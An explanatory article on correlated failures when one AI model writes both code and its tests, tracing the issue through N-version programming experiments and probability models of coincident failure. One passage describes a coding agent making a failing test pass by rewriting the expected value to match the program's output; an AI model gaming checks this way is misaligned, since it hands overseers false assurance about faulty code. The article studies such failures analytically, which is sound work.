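# Correlated failures when AI models write both code and its checks

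## Why does it matter who writes the checks?

Developers usually check a program by running it on examples, comparing it with another program or asking a colleague to read it. They accept it if they find nothing wrong, and seldom prove that it is correct. When a large language model, an AI system that generates text and code, writes a program, it now often writes the tests too. If the model makes the same mistake in both, the tests won't catch it. This concern goes back at least to the 1970s and N-version programming, in which several teams write the same program separately and the system uses the majority output. This helps only to the extent that the teams make different mistakes.

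A small invented case contains most of the problem. A shop needs a function that computes the delivery fee for an order, and its owner gives a model one sentence to work from: "Orders of €50 or more ship free; all other orders pay €5." The model takes "€50 or more" to mean "more than €50" and writes this:

```python
def delivery_fee(total):
    if total > 50:
        return 0
    return 5
```

The owner then asks the same model for tests and gets three:

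```python
assert delivery_fee(30) == 5
assert delivery_fee(50) == 5
assert delivery_fee(80) == 0
```

All three tests pass, and together they run every line of the function, so a tool that measures how much of the code the tests reach would report 100%. But every customer whose order comes to exactly €50 pays €5 too much.

The *specification* is the statement of what the program should do. Here it is the owner's sentence, but it can also be written in formal logic. A *fault* is a mistake in the program text, here a `>` where `>=` belongs. A *failure* is a wrong output or a crash on a particular input. This fault causes a failure only when the order total is 50. An *oracle* is whatever decides whether an output is right. In the three tests it is the value after each `==`, but it can also be a second program, a person or a general property, such as that a larger order never has a higher fee.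 The faulty function satisfies that property. A *check* is any test, reference implementation, review or proof that someone uses to judge code. A *reference implementation* is a second program, trusted to be correct, whose outputs the developer compares with those of the program under test.

What went wrong in the shop's tests is the oracle. The model did pick the one input that matters, and a tester who looked only at the choice of inputs would have been pleased with it. Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026), in *On the risk of coding before testing*, draw the distinction that this calls for. A test *triggers* a fault if it runs the program on an input where the faulty program and a correct one give different outputs. It *detects* the fault only if, in addition, it fails on the faulty program and passes on the correct one. For the delivery fee there are four possibilities:

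| What the tests assert about a €50 order | Result on the faulty program | Result on a correct program | Fault triggered? | Fault detected? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (they try only €30 and €80) | pass | pass | no | no |
| The fee is €5 | pass | fail | yes | no |
| The fee is €2 | fail | fail | yes | no |
| The fee is €0 | fail | pass | yes | yes |

The model's test belongs in the second row, which is worse than the first in one respect. If a developer later corrects the fault in the program, this test will start to fail, and the developer may well conclude that the correction was wrong.

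### What a passing check is worth

For one program and one check, the probability that a fault gets through is a product:

P(undetected fault) = P(code faulty) × P(check passes | code faulty)

The vertical bar means "given that". P(code faulty) describes only the author. The other factor, the *conditional miss rate*, is the probability that a check passes a program, given that the program is faulty. It describes the author and the check together, because the faults are the ones this author makes.

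As a hypothetical example, suppose an author writes 1,000 programs and 100 of them are faulty. A check that misses 5% of the faulty programs lets 5 through, or 0.5% of the total. If the check instead misses 60% of this author's faulty programs, 60 get through, or 6% of the total. That is twelve times as many, even though the author's error rate hasn't changed.

A developer sees only that a program has passed, and a pass looks the same whatever the check's miss rate, so the more useful number is the probability of a fault given a pass. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 programs are faulty and that the check never rejects a correct one. If the check misses 5% of the faulty programs, 905 programs pass and 5 of them are faulty, so a pass lowers the probability of a fault from 10% to about 0.55%. If it misses 60%, 960 pass and 60 of them are faulty, so a pass lowers the probability only to 6.25%.

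The same check can miss 5% of one set of faults and 60% of another. Testers usually measure a check on known faults, some planted on purpose and some collected from other people's programs. If most of those are slips, such as a swapped variable or a missing line, the check may catch 95% of them, a miss rate of 5%. That rate applies to a new author's programs only if their faults are of the same sort. If 42 of the new author's 100 faulty programs contain slips and the other 58 contain misreadings of the specification that the checker shares, the check misses about 2 of the slips and all 58 misreadings, for a miss rate of 60%.

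More tests from the same source do little about this. They reach more inputs and may well catch the last two slips, but any test that touches a misread boundary will have the same wrong expected value. A second check doesn't help either if it is based on the same misreading. At least 58 of the 100 faulty programs would get past two checks that each miss 60%, compared with the 36 expected if the checks were independent (0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36).

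As models improve, P(code faulty) may shrink until the quality of the checks hardly matters, but that depends on which faults disappear. If only 1% of programs are faulty, even a 60% miss rate leaves just 0.6% of all programs faulty and undetected, about the same share as the careful check left with the weaker author. But if the author in the example stopped making slips altogether, the number of faulty programs would fall from 100 to 58, while the number that get through would fall only from 60 to 58. The conditional miss rate would rise to 100%, since the only faults left would be those that the check cannot detect.

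### How much code AI models now write

By their own figures, Anthropic and Google used AI to write most of their new code in 2026. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* attributes to its Claude models more than 80% of the code merged into the company's codebase as of May. The company attributed more than 90% of contributions in September to Claude, according to *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs*, Business Standard's report on its filing for a stock-market listing. Google's chief executive Pichai (2026) reported in *Cloud Next '26* that the share of new code that AI generates and engineers approve had reached 75% by April, up from 50% the previous autumn.

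All of these figures are self-reported, and they measure different things. The May figure counts lines that went into production. Infobae's *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre* (2026) pointed out that the filing behind the September figure does not define "contribution", which could mean a line, an edit or a whole set of changes. The filing also does not disclose how much of the generated code reaches production without human retouching, and in it Anthropic concedes that no third party has verified several of its operating metrics. Some of the increase from 80% to 90% may therefore come from a difference in what was counted.

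Anthropic's engineers now spend more of their time directing and reviewing Claude's work than typing code themselves. There is more code than people can read, and Anthropic describes human code review as a new bottleneck, so an automated Claude reviewer checks proposed changes for bugs and security flaws before they can merge. This is a reasonable response to the volume, but it means that Claude reviews code Claude wrote. The reviewer's miss rate on Claude's own faults therefore matters most, and it may differ from its miss rate on faults made by people.

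### Where a shared error comes from

Testers have long wanted the oracle to be independent of the program under test. Konstantinou and colleagues start by observing that a model that produces both may violate this condition without anyone noticing. Independence can fail in three ways, which have different remedies.

The simplest cause of correlated failure is a shared specification. Suppose the shop's owner wants free delivery from €50 upwards but writes "orders over €50 ship free". A model that reads this correctly will write `total > 50`, a correct test will assert that a €50 order is charged €5 for delivery, and a mathematical proof that the program meets its specification will succeed, but the customer will still pay too much. The mistake is in the specification, so the author and checker both inherit it, however different they are from each other. Ambiguous wording is a milder case.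 If the owner writes that half the delivery fee applies to orders "from €50 to €100", one reader may include a €100 order and another may leave it out. Their disagreement will reveal the ambiguity, but it will go unnoticed if both choose the same wrong reading.

Failures can also be correlated because the code and its checks share a maker, meaning that the checker is the same model that wrote the code or one with similar training. Even when the specification is clear, as it was in the opening case, the model may tend to misread that kind of sentence. Konstantinou and colleagues argue that one model given two tasks on the same problem is likely to bring similar assumptions and reasoning to both, so that a misread requirement or a mishandled boundary turns up in both the code and the test. The error may not repeat, though, because a model's output varies from one attempt to the next. It is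 harder to guess how far the argument extends to models from different companies. They differ in design and in some of their training, but they have learned from much the same kinds of public text and code and may have picked up the same habits.

The last cause is shared context, where the checker has seen the code. A language model produces its output one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, and each token depends on all the text before it. If that text includes a faulty program, the model draws on the program when it works out the expected values. In the shop's case, a model that has `if total > 50` in front of it can arrive at "a €50 order pays €5" by tracing the code, without going back to the owner's sentence. Konstantinou and colleagues use the term *error propagation* for a fault in generated code that reappears as a wrong expectation in the tests generated for it. The code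 can enter the context because a developer pastes it into the request for tests, or because the request comes later in the same conversation.

Showing the code to the test writer is nonetheless common practice, and it is appropriate for regression tests, which record what a program does today so that developers will notice if a later change alters it. Because the program's present behaviour serves as the oracle and is assumed correct, a regression test cannot reveal a fault that is already there. Many tools that generate tests with language models aim to produce regression tests. The problem arises when someone treats a pass from such a test as evidence that the program meets its specification.

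Something similar can happen when a coding agent (an AI model with software that lets it edit files, run programs and correct itself) responds to a failed test. Either the program or the test may be wrong, and an agent that is free to edit both can make the test pass by changing the expected value to whatever the program returned, which makes the oracle a copy of the output. Konstantinou and colleagues prevented this in their experiments by letting the model repair only compilation errors, which stop a test from running at all, and leaving the assertions as the model first wrote them.

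In the delivery-fee case all three conditions hold, since the same model wrote the tests from the same sentence in the same conversation. The wrong `5` in the test could have come from the wording, from a habit of the model or from the code above it, and the test doesn't show which. To find out, an experimenter has to change one condition at a time. Opening a fresh session and giving the model only the specification removes the code but keeps the same model and wording. Having another company's model test the program changes the model but keeps the code in view. Neither step helps find the mistake if the specification is plainly wrong. That requires information from outside the text, such as the owner's answer about the right delivery fee for a €50 order, or a record of what the shop has charged for such orders until now.

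## Did programs written separately by people fail independently?

Engineers often protect a machine against a worn-out part by installing a spare. Spare copies of a program don't protect against its faults, because every copy has the same faults and fails on the same inputs. In 1977 Liming Chen and Algirdas Avizienis proposed *N-version programming*, in which N teams each write a version from the same specification without communicating, and software called the voter picks the majority output. With three versions, the system gives the right answer as long as at least two of them do.

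A majority vote cannot settle a disagreement between two versions of a program, but the disagreement still serves as a warning. Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, describe two systems of the time that worked this way. On the Airbus A310, two programs controlled the slats and flaps, and the system disconnected itself if their outputs stayed too far apart. Swedish State Railways used two programs to control its signals around Gothenburg, and the signals turned red when the programs disagreed.

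Avizienis conjectured that programmers who work apart will seldom make mistakes that produce similar wrong outputs at the same point, but he did not quantify "seldom". Engineers who calculated the reliability of such systems often made the stronger assumption of *failure independence*, that one version's failure on an input does not change the probability that another fails on it. Under this assumption, if each of three versions fails with probability p, two or more fail together with probability 3p²(1 − p) + p³, which is close to 3p² when p is small.

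Independent failures would solve a hard problem in aviation. The US Federal Aviation Administration in practice requires critical airliner systems to fail no more than once in a billion hours of operation, or in a billion landings. Nobody can test a program long enough to confirm that rate directly. But if failures are independent, three versions that each fail 18 times in a million are enough, since 3 × 0.000018² is about one in a billion. A few hundred thousand test runs can support a claim of 18 in a million.

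Some proponents also hoped to save money. If voting among the versions makes the system reliable, each version can be less reliable than a single program would have to be. Someone had suggested buying the versions by mail order from hobbyists.

The early experiments could not settle whether separately written programs fail independently. In two of them, the researchers treated an output as correct whenever both versions agreed on it, so they could not have noticed a mistake that both versions made. Other experiments found shared faults, but their designs did not allow a statistical test.

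### The launch interceptor experiment

John Knight at the University of Virginia and Nancy Leveson at the University of California, Irvine designed their experiment around such a test. They had 27 graduate students and senior undergraduates, nine from Virginia and eighteen from Irvine, each write a Pascal program from the same specification.

The problem came from an aerospace company and concerned an imaginary anti-missile system. The program receives a set of parameters and up to 100 points on a plane, which represent radar echoes. It evaluates fifteen conditions, such as whether a group of points fits inside a circle of a given radius, combines the results using rules also given in the input, and decides whether to launch an interceptor. Another group had found ambiguities in the specification during an earlier experiment, so Knight and Leveson could rewrite it before their own students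 saw it.

The students knew that the study was about independent development, and their instructors told them not to discuss the work with each other. They asked questions and received answers by email, and if a question exposed a general flaw in the specification, all the students received the answer. They had fifteen sample inputs with correct outputs for debugging. On average, they spent about 5 hours reading the specification, 16 designing and writing the program, and 27 debugging it.

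Each program then had to pass an acceptance test of 200 random inputs. Knight and Leveson generated a different set for each program, because a common set would have removed the same faults from all of them and made the accepted programs look more independent than they were.

In the main trial, all 27 programs processed one million random inputs between May and September 1984. For each input, a program had to produce 241 true-or-false values: a 15-by-15 table, a list of fifteen conditions and the launch decision. Knight and Leveson compared all 241 with the output of a twenty-eighth program, the "gold" program, which had already run on several million test cases in the earlier experiment. A single wrong value or a crash counted as a failure. The gold program could itself have been wrong, but a fault it shared with all 27 would only have hidden further coincident failures. Each input represented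 an unusual event on the radar. If one such event occurred every ten minutes, a million would correspond to about twenty years of use.

Six of the 27 programs never failed on any of the million inputs, and 23 were right on more than 99.9% of them. The worst program failed 9,656 times, a little under 1%, and the average was about 700 failures per program. But two or more programs failed on the same input in 1,255 cases, and in two of those cases eight programs failed.

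### How many coincident failures would chance produce?

Programs that fail independently will still sometimes fail on the same input, so the number 1,255 means little without a comparison. Knight and Leveson calculated one from each program's own failure rate. Write p₁ for the share of the million inputs on which program 1 failed, p₂ for program 2, and so on. If failures are independent, the probability that no program fails on a given input is

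P₀ = (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − p₂₇)

and the probability that exactly one fails is

P₁ = P₀ × [p₁/(1 − p₁) + p₂/(1 − p₂) + … + p₂₇/(1 − p₂₇)]

What remains is the probability that two or more fail:

P_more = 1 − P₀ − P₁

Based on the published failure counts, the expected number of such inputs in a million is between 126 and 127. As a rough check, if failures are independent, two particular programs fail together with probability pᵢpⱼ, the product of their individual failure probabilities. Adding this up over all 351 pairs gives just under 128 inputs per million, a slight overcount because it includes inputs with three failures more than once.

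| Programs failing on the same input | Inputs observed | Inputs expected under independence |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 551 | 126 |
| 3 | 343 | 0.45 |
| 4 or more | 361 | less than 0.01 |

The test itself asks how far 1,255 lies from the expected count, measured in standard deviations. With n inputs, of which K defeat two or more programs,

z = (K − nP_more) / √(nP_more(1 − P_more))

The observed count, K = 1,255, is about 100 standard deviations above the expected count of about 126, with a standard deviation of about 11. Knight and Leveson report z = 100.51. A value above 2.33 would have been enough to reject independence at the 99% level.

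Some pairs of programs contributed more to this excess than others. The two that failed most often, number 22 from Irvine and number 3 from Virginia, failed together on 52 inputs, compared with about 22 expected by chance. Number 8, from Virginia, failed on only 323 inputs, but number 20, from Irvine, failed on all of them too. Independence predicts 0.3 shared failures for that pair. A developer who checked program 8 against program 20 would have seen its correct outputs confirmed, but would never have had a correct output to compare with a wrong one. The check could have revealed an error only if the two wrong outputs differed.

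Still, most of the inputs that caused any failure made only one program fail. There were about 15,200 of these, and roughly one in thirteen failure-causing inputs affected several programs. No input made more than eight of the 27 programs fail, so a majority vote among all of them would have been right on all one million inputs. Knight and Leveson pointed out that using more programs might achieve a required reliability, provided that the engineer predicts that reliability from a model that allows for coincident errors.

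### Faults that several programmers shared

The trial exposed 45 faults in the 27 programs. Some were ordinary programming slips. In one program, a function returned no value along one of its paths, so the result was whatever happened to be in memory. This caused 607 failures. In another, the programmer typed `y[i]` instead of `y[j]`, which caused 1,297 failures.

The shared faults were subtler. Four programmers compared the cosines of two angles when the specification asked them to compare the angles themselves. This is harmless in exact arithmetic, because each angle between 0 and 180 degrees has a different cosine. But computers round numbers, and the students had to use a supplied comparison function that ignored very small differences. Near zero, the cosine hardly changes as the angle does. For example, angles of 0.001 and 0.002 radians have cosines of about 0.9999995 and 0.9999980,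 so a comparison that ignores differences below 0.00001 treats the cosines as equal even though one angle is twice the other.

Programmers can make the same mistake and still write programs that mostly fail on different inputs. The cosine fault caused between 71 and 206 failures in each of the four programs, but it made more than one of them fail on the same input only eight times. Eight is still far more than chance would produce, since even a pair with the two highest possible counts would be expected to share only 0.04 failures.

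Another mistake was in testing whether three points lie on a straight line. A program can do this by measuring the angle at one point between the lines to the other two. If the points are in line, the angle is 0 degrees when the chosen point is at one end and 180 degrees when it is between the others. More than one programmer checked for 0 and forgot 180. One program failed 231 times because of this and another failed 37 times, and whenever the second failed, the first did too. The numbers differ because the two programs used the angle in different ways.

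Knight and Leveson attributed the cosine fault to a poor understanding of numerical analysis and the missing 180 degrees to an incomplete analysis of cases. They did not think the specification was to blame for either mistake. About half of all the faults involved two or more programs. One explanation they offered is that some parts of a problem are harder for everyone. Another is that compilers and tests catch random slips but leave shared misconceptions behind. If the second is right, ordinary debugging makes the remaining faults more alike.

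Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) later analysed the same programs in *Analysis of faults in an N-version software experiment* and confirmed that some programmers had made equivalent logical errors. They also found correlated failures in programs whose errors seemed quite different. They attributed this to special cases in the input that cause difficulty in several parts of the solution. Two programmers may make mistakes at different steps, but the same awkward arrangement of points triggers both mistakes.

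A fault makes a program fail on some region of the space of possible inputs. *Detection of Faults and Software Reliability Analysis* (Knight, 1987) maps these regions for two of the launch interceptor faults by varying two coordinates and holding the others fixed. Both regions were solid, with no correct outputs inside them at the resolution used, but one was billions of times larger than the other. Two programs fail together wherever the regions of their faults overlap, whether or not the faulty lines of code have anything in common. We therefore can't tell how often two programs will fail together by comparing their faults.

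The structure of a problem can also make failures coincide. Bishop (1995), in *Review of Software Design Diversity*, describes an effect that he and a colleague named *error masking*. Suppose a program raises an alarm if any of several conditions is true, and it sometimes computes one of them wrongly. The alarm goes off anyway if another condition is true, so the mistake shows only when all the others are false, which happens with probability P₀. If two programs make such internal mistakes independently, at rates a and b, their visible failure rates are aP₀ and bP₀. If the visible failures were also independent, they would coincide at a rate of abP₀². But both mistakes become visible on the same occasions, so the actual rate is abP₀, which is 1/P₀ times as high. If the other conditions are all false on one input in fifty, the programs fail together fifty times as often as they would if their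 visible failures were independent.

The launch interceptor problem has many such "or" conditions. Bishop reports that masking could raise coincident failures there by a factor of ten to a hundred, and suggests that the problem may be close to a worst case. The observed excess, 1,255 inputs against 126, is a factor of ten. This is a serious reason not to apply the figure to other programs. But masking alone doesn't explain the two shared misconceptions, and dependent failures also appeared in a later experiment where there was little scope for masking.

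### The dispute over the experiment

Avizienis and his former students John Kelly, Michael Lyu and Mark Joseph rejected the result for years, mostly arguing that better development methods would have removed the shared faults. Knight and Leveson (1990) quoted their objections at length and answered them in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*.

Critics of Knight and Leveson's experiment complained that the programmers were students doing a class assignment. At UCLA, pairs of programmers had worked for twelve weeks on a full-time research salary. Knight and Leveson replied that the UCLA programmers were also students, and that nobody had explained why a salary would make two people's mistakes less alike. They thought professionals might well fail together more often, because students' errors are likely to be more random. Their own evidence against the complaint was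 slight. The faults of an Irvine participant with more than ten years of professional scientific programming experience correlated with those of a Virginia student with no such experience.

Avizienis also objected to a "casual programming process" without documented rules for isolating the programmers or communicating with them. Knight and Leveson answered that not imposing one method on all the students did not mean the students had none. They had enforced isolation as UCLA did, and as a further safeguard, some of the programmers were 3,000 miles apart and did not know each other. If contact between classmates had caused the coincident failures, the failures should have clustered within each university, but every shared fault involved programs from both universities.

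Avizienis and Lyu argued that the problem was too small to leave much room for diversity. Its specification was six pages long, compared with 64 for the UCLA flight-control experiment. The reply seems to me the stronger argument in the exchange.

Knight and Leveson deliberately kept their specification short, stating what the program must do but not how. The UCLA specification was long because it prescribed algorithms, variables and data structures, and it required the programs to compare intermediate results in a fixed order. This pushed the six versions towards the same design, and Knight and Leveson thought most of the remaining differences were syntactic. Their own programs averaged 554 lines and the UCLA Pascal program had 1,288, while a medium-sized program in industry had at least 50,000.

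Joseph considered 200 acceptance tests far too few for critical software. Knight and Leveson agreed that their procedure was inadequate for a system on which lives depend, but noted that the students had already tested their programs and that few programs failed the acceptance test. More testing might not have helped much. In a study of eight program versions, Timothy Shimeall and Leveson had found that extensive testing was unlikely to reveal the faults behind correlated failures. Knight and Leveson suggested a reason that applies to any check written by people: if programmers are likely to make a certain mistake, whoever writes the test data is likely to make it too. They offered this as a plausible explanation, since no experiment had yet measured it.

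Joseph also objected to the definition of failure, arguing that if two of three versions are wrong in different ways, no wrong answer has a majority, so the system has not given a wrong answer. Knight and Leveson replied that a system that gives no answer when one is needed has still failed. They also repeated the vote separately for each of the 241 values, as a critic had proposed, and the results did not change.

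The critics' other line of attack was that their own experiments had come out differently. In the UCLA flight-control study, only one pair of identical faults turned up among the 82 that the teams removed before acceptance, and one more pair among the five that later testing found. But these are counts of faults. A voter compares outputs, and as the launch interceptor programs had shown, different faults can produce coincident failures. Knight and Leveson could find no published test of independence from that study. Their comparison of the experiments shows how little the others could say on the question:

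| Experiment | Versions | Inputs | Average failure rate of one version | Average failure rate of three versions voting | Independence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen, 1978 | 7 | 32 | not reported | 0.10 | not tested |
| Kelly, 1983 | 18 | 100 | 0.27 | 0.20 | not tested |
| Knight and Leveson, 1986 | 27 | 1,000,000 | 0.0007 | 0.00004 | rejected |
| UCLA flight control, 1987 | 6 | 1,000 | not reported | not reported | not tested |
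| NASA, 1991 | 20 | 921,000 | 0.006 | 0.0002 | rejected |

The rates in different rows are not strictly comparable. Kelly, for example, may have chosen his 100 inputs to include difficult cases.

Avizienis even objected to the word "experiment" because, he said, nobody could repeat the procedure. Knight and Leveson had published both the procedure and the specification, and researchers have since reused the specification. Shape of Code's *reliability via n version programming* (2026) describes a repetition with programs written by AI models.

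Later work gave the critics some support on one point. Bishop reviews a flight-control experiment that Lyu ran with stricter communication rules and much more acceptance testing than the launch interceptor experiment. After two rounds of testing, eleven of its twelve versions had no known fault, compared with six of 27 in the earlier experiment. A careful process can evidently leave fewer faults for programs to share, but this does not establish that the remaining failures are independent.

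### The NASA experiment

The most direct test of the critics' argument came from a NASA experiment in which Kelly took part. *Development of N-version software samples for an experiment in software fault tolerance* describes how twenty teams of two at four American universities wrote programs from a common specification and submitted more than 200 questions about it. The programs processed data from an aircraft's inertial measurement unit, a set of redundant sensors used to calculate acceleration. Each program had to identify failed sensors and continue using the others.

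Eckhardt, Caglayan and colleagues published the results in 1991 in *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability*. They estimated the reliability of multi-version systems under a model that allowed for dependent failures and compared it with the reliability expected if failures were independent. According to Knight and Leveson, the NASA group used a development method close to UCLA's and found, as they themselves had, that the failures were not independent.

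Bishop attributes much of the dependence to nearly identical faults, which arose when programmers misunderstood the specification or the problem. But two dissimilar faults also caused many coincident failures. Both were in the code that detects broken sensors, and both tended to take effect when a sensor's status changed. One program might then use too many sensors and another too few, for unrelated reasons, and both would get the acceleration wrong at the same moment. There was little opportunity for error masking in this application, so the peculiarities of the launch interceptor problem cannot explain the result.

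### Did voting help anyway?

Voting can still reduce failures when programs do not fail independently. In the launch interceptor experiment, an average program failed on about 700 inputs in a million, while an average trio, over all 2,925 possible trios, produced a wrong majority vote on about 37, a reduction by a factor of 19. If the programs had failed independently, an average trio would have failed on about one input in a million, a reduction by a factor of more than 600. Assuming independence would therefore have overstated the benefit of voting by a factor of more than thirty.

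Trios also varied widely around the average. In the NASA experiment, 60% to 80% of trios masked every failure, depending on the operating conditions, but for one trio in ten the vote reduced failures by a fifth or less. Bishop gives an average improvement of only four times, whereas the rounded rates in Knight and Leveson's table imply thirty times. The gap probably comes from different weightings of the operating conditions, because the benefit varied greatly between them.

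Part of the benefit of voting comes from the chance that most of the programs have no faults. If each program is fault-free with probability q, at least two of three are fault-free with probability q²(3 − 2q). At q = 0.5 this is also 0.5, so three programs are no safer than one by this measure. At q = 0.9 the risk falls from 10% for one program to 2.8% for three, and at q = 0.99 from 1% to about 0.03%. Bishop concludes that voting is most trustworthy when the programs are already good, and that it does not replace careful quality control. The calculation is pessimistic because it ignores cases where voting masks faults that differ between programs, but optimistic because it treats the programs' chances of being fault-free as independent.

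Three programs also cost more than one, and a developer could spend the same money on improving a single program. Les Hatton argued in 1997 that buying three would usually be better. *N-version design Versus one Good Version* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2000) summarises his case. Hatton accepted that the versions' failures are dependent, but thought a vote among three programs of ordinary quality would still be more reliable than one state-of-the-art program. On the launch interceptor figures, a single program would have to be 19 times better than the average to match three voting together. He also argued that the advantage of diversity grows as the required reliability rises.

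Much of that factor of 19 came from one bad program. Littlewood and colleagues recalculated the averages after removing the worst versions one at a time, to roughly imitate a better development process. Without number 22, which accounted for about half of the failures, the average failure rate of a single program fell by half, but the rate for a trio hardly changed, and the factor dropped to 11. Much of the vote's benefit had come from protecting against the choice of the worst program. After four removals the factor was 7. It then rose unevenly, reaching 92 after fifteen removals, which is the pattern Hatton expected. But by then trios failed so rarely that four inputs on which two of the twelve remaining programs failed together would account for the trios' entire failure rate.

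The NASA data suggest the opposite. NASA's researchers ran the programs under six conditions, with different simulated sensor failures. In the two conditions where single programs failed most often, on about 3% and 0.6% of inputs, a trio was 12 and 64 times better than a single program, respectively. In the four conditions where single programs were most reliable, a trio was only two to five times better. If this pattern is general, voting helps least in the systems that need the highest reliability. Littlewood and colleagues concede that neither experiment was designed to answer the question, and their preliminary modelling showed that dependence can either rise or fall as programs improve. They therefore reject Hatton's general rule without proposing the opposite rule.

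In 2001, Lui Sha argued that a developer with a limited budget should almost always build one reliable program instead of three whose outputs are put to a vote, according to *N-Version Programming... For the nth Time* (2009). *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) found clear evidence that diversity brings some gain over a single version, but no agreement on how much.

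The choice depends on how strongly the particular programs' failures are correlated, which a developer can't calculate from their separate failure rates. Littlewood and colleagues point out that measuring this correlation is no easier than measuring the reliability of the whole system, because good programs fail together so rarely that it takes a very long time to observe enough cases.

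## Why do separate authors fail on the same inputs?

If delivery is free on orders of "€50 or more", two programmers who have never met can both charge for delivery on a €50 order because the phrase is easy to misread at that value. Both would still handle orders of €30 and €80 correctly. Eckhardt and Lee (1985) built a probability model of this effect in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, a year before Knight and Leveson published their experiment. The model explains why working apart doesn't make failures independent, and with small changes it also describes a program and the check on it.

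The model is based on the *difficulty function*, t(x). If people separately wrote a very large number of programs from one specification, t(x) would be the share of those programs that fail on input x. It is also the probability that a program drawn at random from them fails on x. If three programmers in ten would write `>` where the shop needs `>=`, then t(50) is at least 0.3, while t(30) may be close to zero.

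Difficulty in this sense depends on the authors as well as on the input. In their 2001 review of these models, Littlewood and colleagues imagine a task with only four possible programs, which developers write with probabilities 0.1, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.3. The first three fail on a certain input, so that input's difficulty is 0.1 + 0.2 + 0.4 = 0.7. Training that led developers to write the fourth program more often would lower the difficulty without changing the input.

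### Two authors who find the same inputs hard

Suppose a customer buys programs from two developers who have not communicated. In the model, this means drawing two programs independently from the same population. On a given input x, each fails with probability t(x), regardless of whether the other fails, so both fail with probability t(x)².

In use, nobody knows which input will come next. Write E[ ] for the average over all inputs, counting each one according to how often it occurs. A single program then fails with probability E[t], and two programs fail together with probability E[t²]. The variance of t measures how much the difficulty differs between inputs, and by definition it equals E[t²] − E[t]². Rearranging gives Eckhardt and Lee's result:

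P(both fail) = E[t²] = E[t]² + Var(t)

Multiplying the two failure rates gives E[t]². The variance of t is never negative, and it is zero only if t is the same for every input that can occur. So if some inputs are harder than others, authors who never communicate will still fail together more often than they would by chance.

Eckhardt and Lee compare two separately written programs to two coins. Under one set of conditions each coin lands tails with probability 0.4, and under another with probability 0.6. If the conditions are equally likely, each coin lands tails half the time, but both land tails with probability 0.5 × 0.4² + 0.5 × 0.6² = 0.26 instead of 0.25. Neither coin affects the other, but both are tossed under the same conditions each time, just as both programs run on the same input.

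With software the effect can be much larger, because most inputs are easy and a few are very hard. Suppose that 1% of inputs have a difficulty of 0.3 and the rest have a difficulty of 0.0001:

| Inputs | Share of all inputs | t | Contribution to E[t] | Contribution to E[t²] |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | 1% | 0.3 | 0.003 | 0.0009 |
| Other | 99% | 0.0001 | 0.000099 | 0.00000001 |
| All | 100% | | 0.003099 | 0.00090001 |

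Each program fails on about 0.31% of inputs. If the failures were independent, both would fail on about 0.00096% of inputs (0.003099²). They fail together on 0.09%, which is 94 times as often.

When one program fails on an input, that input is more likely to be a hard one. Before either program runs, there is a 1% chance that the input is hard. Once the first program has failed, that chance is 0.003/0.003099, or about 97%. The second program then has about a 29% chance of failing, compared with 0.31% before either program ran.

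More capable authors don't necessarily reduce this dependence. If t fell by 90% on every input, E[t]² and E[t²] would both fall by 99%, and joint failures would still be 94 times as common as independence predicts. If the authors eliminated only their failures on the easy inputs, that factor would rise to 100. A low failure rate is therefore not evidence of independence.

A majority vote among three of these programs would be wrong on about 0.22% of inputs, hardly better than the 0.31% for one program. Eckhardt and Lee work through a less extreme case, in which no program fails on about 99% of inputs and only one in ten fails on even the hardest. The average program fails on two inputs in 10,000. Bringing the failure rate below one in a billion would take a vote among five programs if failures were independent, but it takes seventeen in their model.

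Voting raises the chance of a wrong answer on any input where more than half of the authors fail. If t(x) = 0.6, a single program is wrong with a probability of 60%, the majority of three with 64.8% and the majority of five with 68.3%. As the number of programs grows, the vote becomes almost certain to be wrong on every such input. Voting helps on average whenever there is no input on which more than half of the population fails, but a developer who knows only that the average program rarely fails can't tell whether this condition holds.

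### Authors who find different inputs hard

Eckhardt and Lee draw both programs from one population. *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software* (Littlewood and Miller, 1989) allows for two populations. One program comes from method A, with difficulty function tA, and the other from method B, with difficulty function tB. A method is any set of constraints on how people write the program, such as the language they use or how they test it.

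On a given input, both programs fail with probability tA(x)tB(x). The *covariance* of two quantities is the average of their product minus the product of their averages, so over all inputs

P(both fail) = E[tA tB] = E[tA]E[tB] + Cov(tA, tB)

If the methods have the same difficulty function, the covariance is the variance of that function and the formula reduces to Eckhardt and Lee's. But unlike a variance, a covariance can be negative, in which case the two programs fail together less often than if their failures were independent.

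In the numerical example, suppose method B also has a difficulty of 0.3 on 1% of inputs and 0.0001 on the rest, but its hard inputs are all easy for method A. Both programs still fail on 0.31% of inputs, but they fail together on only about 0.00006%. That is one-sixteenth of the rate expected if their failures were independent, and about 1/1,500 of the rate for two programs written by the same method.

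Two methods, A and B, are therefore "different" in the relevant sense if the inputs that are hard for one are easy for the other. Writing the programs in different languages or hiring two companies makes the methods different only if it has that effect. If just 1% of A's hard inputs are also hard for B, the covariance rises to zero and joint failures are as common as independence predicts. If the overlap is 10%, joint failures are about nine times as common as under independence.

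There is little evidence for negative covariance. According to Littlewood and colleagues, Littlewood and Miller calculated a positive correlation from Knight and Leveson's programs and a negative one from an experiment in which researchers had planted the errors. Littlewood and colleagues call the second case rather contrived, and add that a real project would never have the dozens of programs needed to establish such a correlation.

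Still, the failures of particular faults can be negatively correlated for ordinary reasons. Teams in England, Norway and Finland each programmed a simple protection system for a nuclear reactor. In a follow-up study, researchers switched individual faults on and off to measure how often each pair caused coincident failures. Bishop reports that the results ranged from far more often than independence predicts to far less. The strongly negative pairs occurred in similar functions with a yes-or-no output. One program's wrong answers were always "yes" and the other's always "no", so they could never both be wrong on an input with the same correct answer. Similarly, an author who tends to reject valid orders and a tester who tends to accept invalid ones would be less likely to fail on the same orders.

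Without knowing either difficulty function, a developer can rely on one general result. The square (tA − tB)² is never negative, so neither is its average, and expanding that average gives

E[tA tB] ≤ ½(E[tA²] + E[tB²])

Both members of a mixed pair therefore fail together no more often than the average for an all-A pair and an all-B pair. If the two unmixed pairs are equally good, a mixed pair is at least as good as either.

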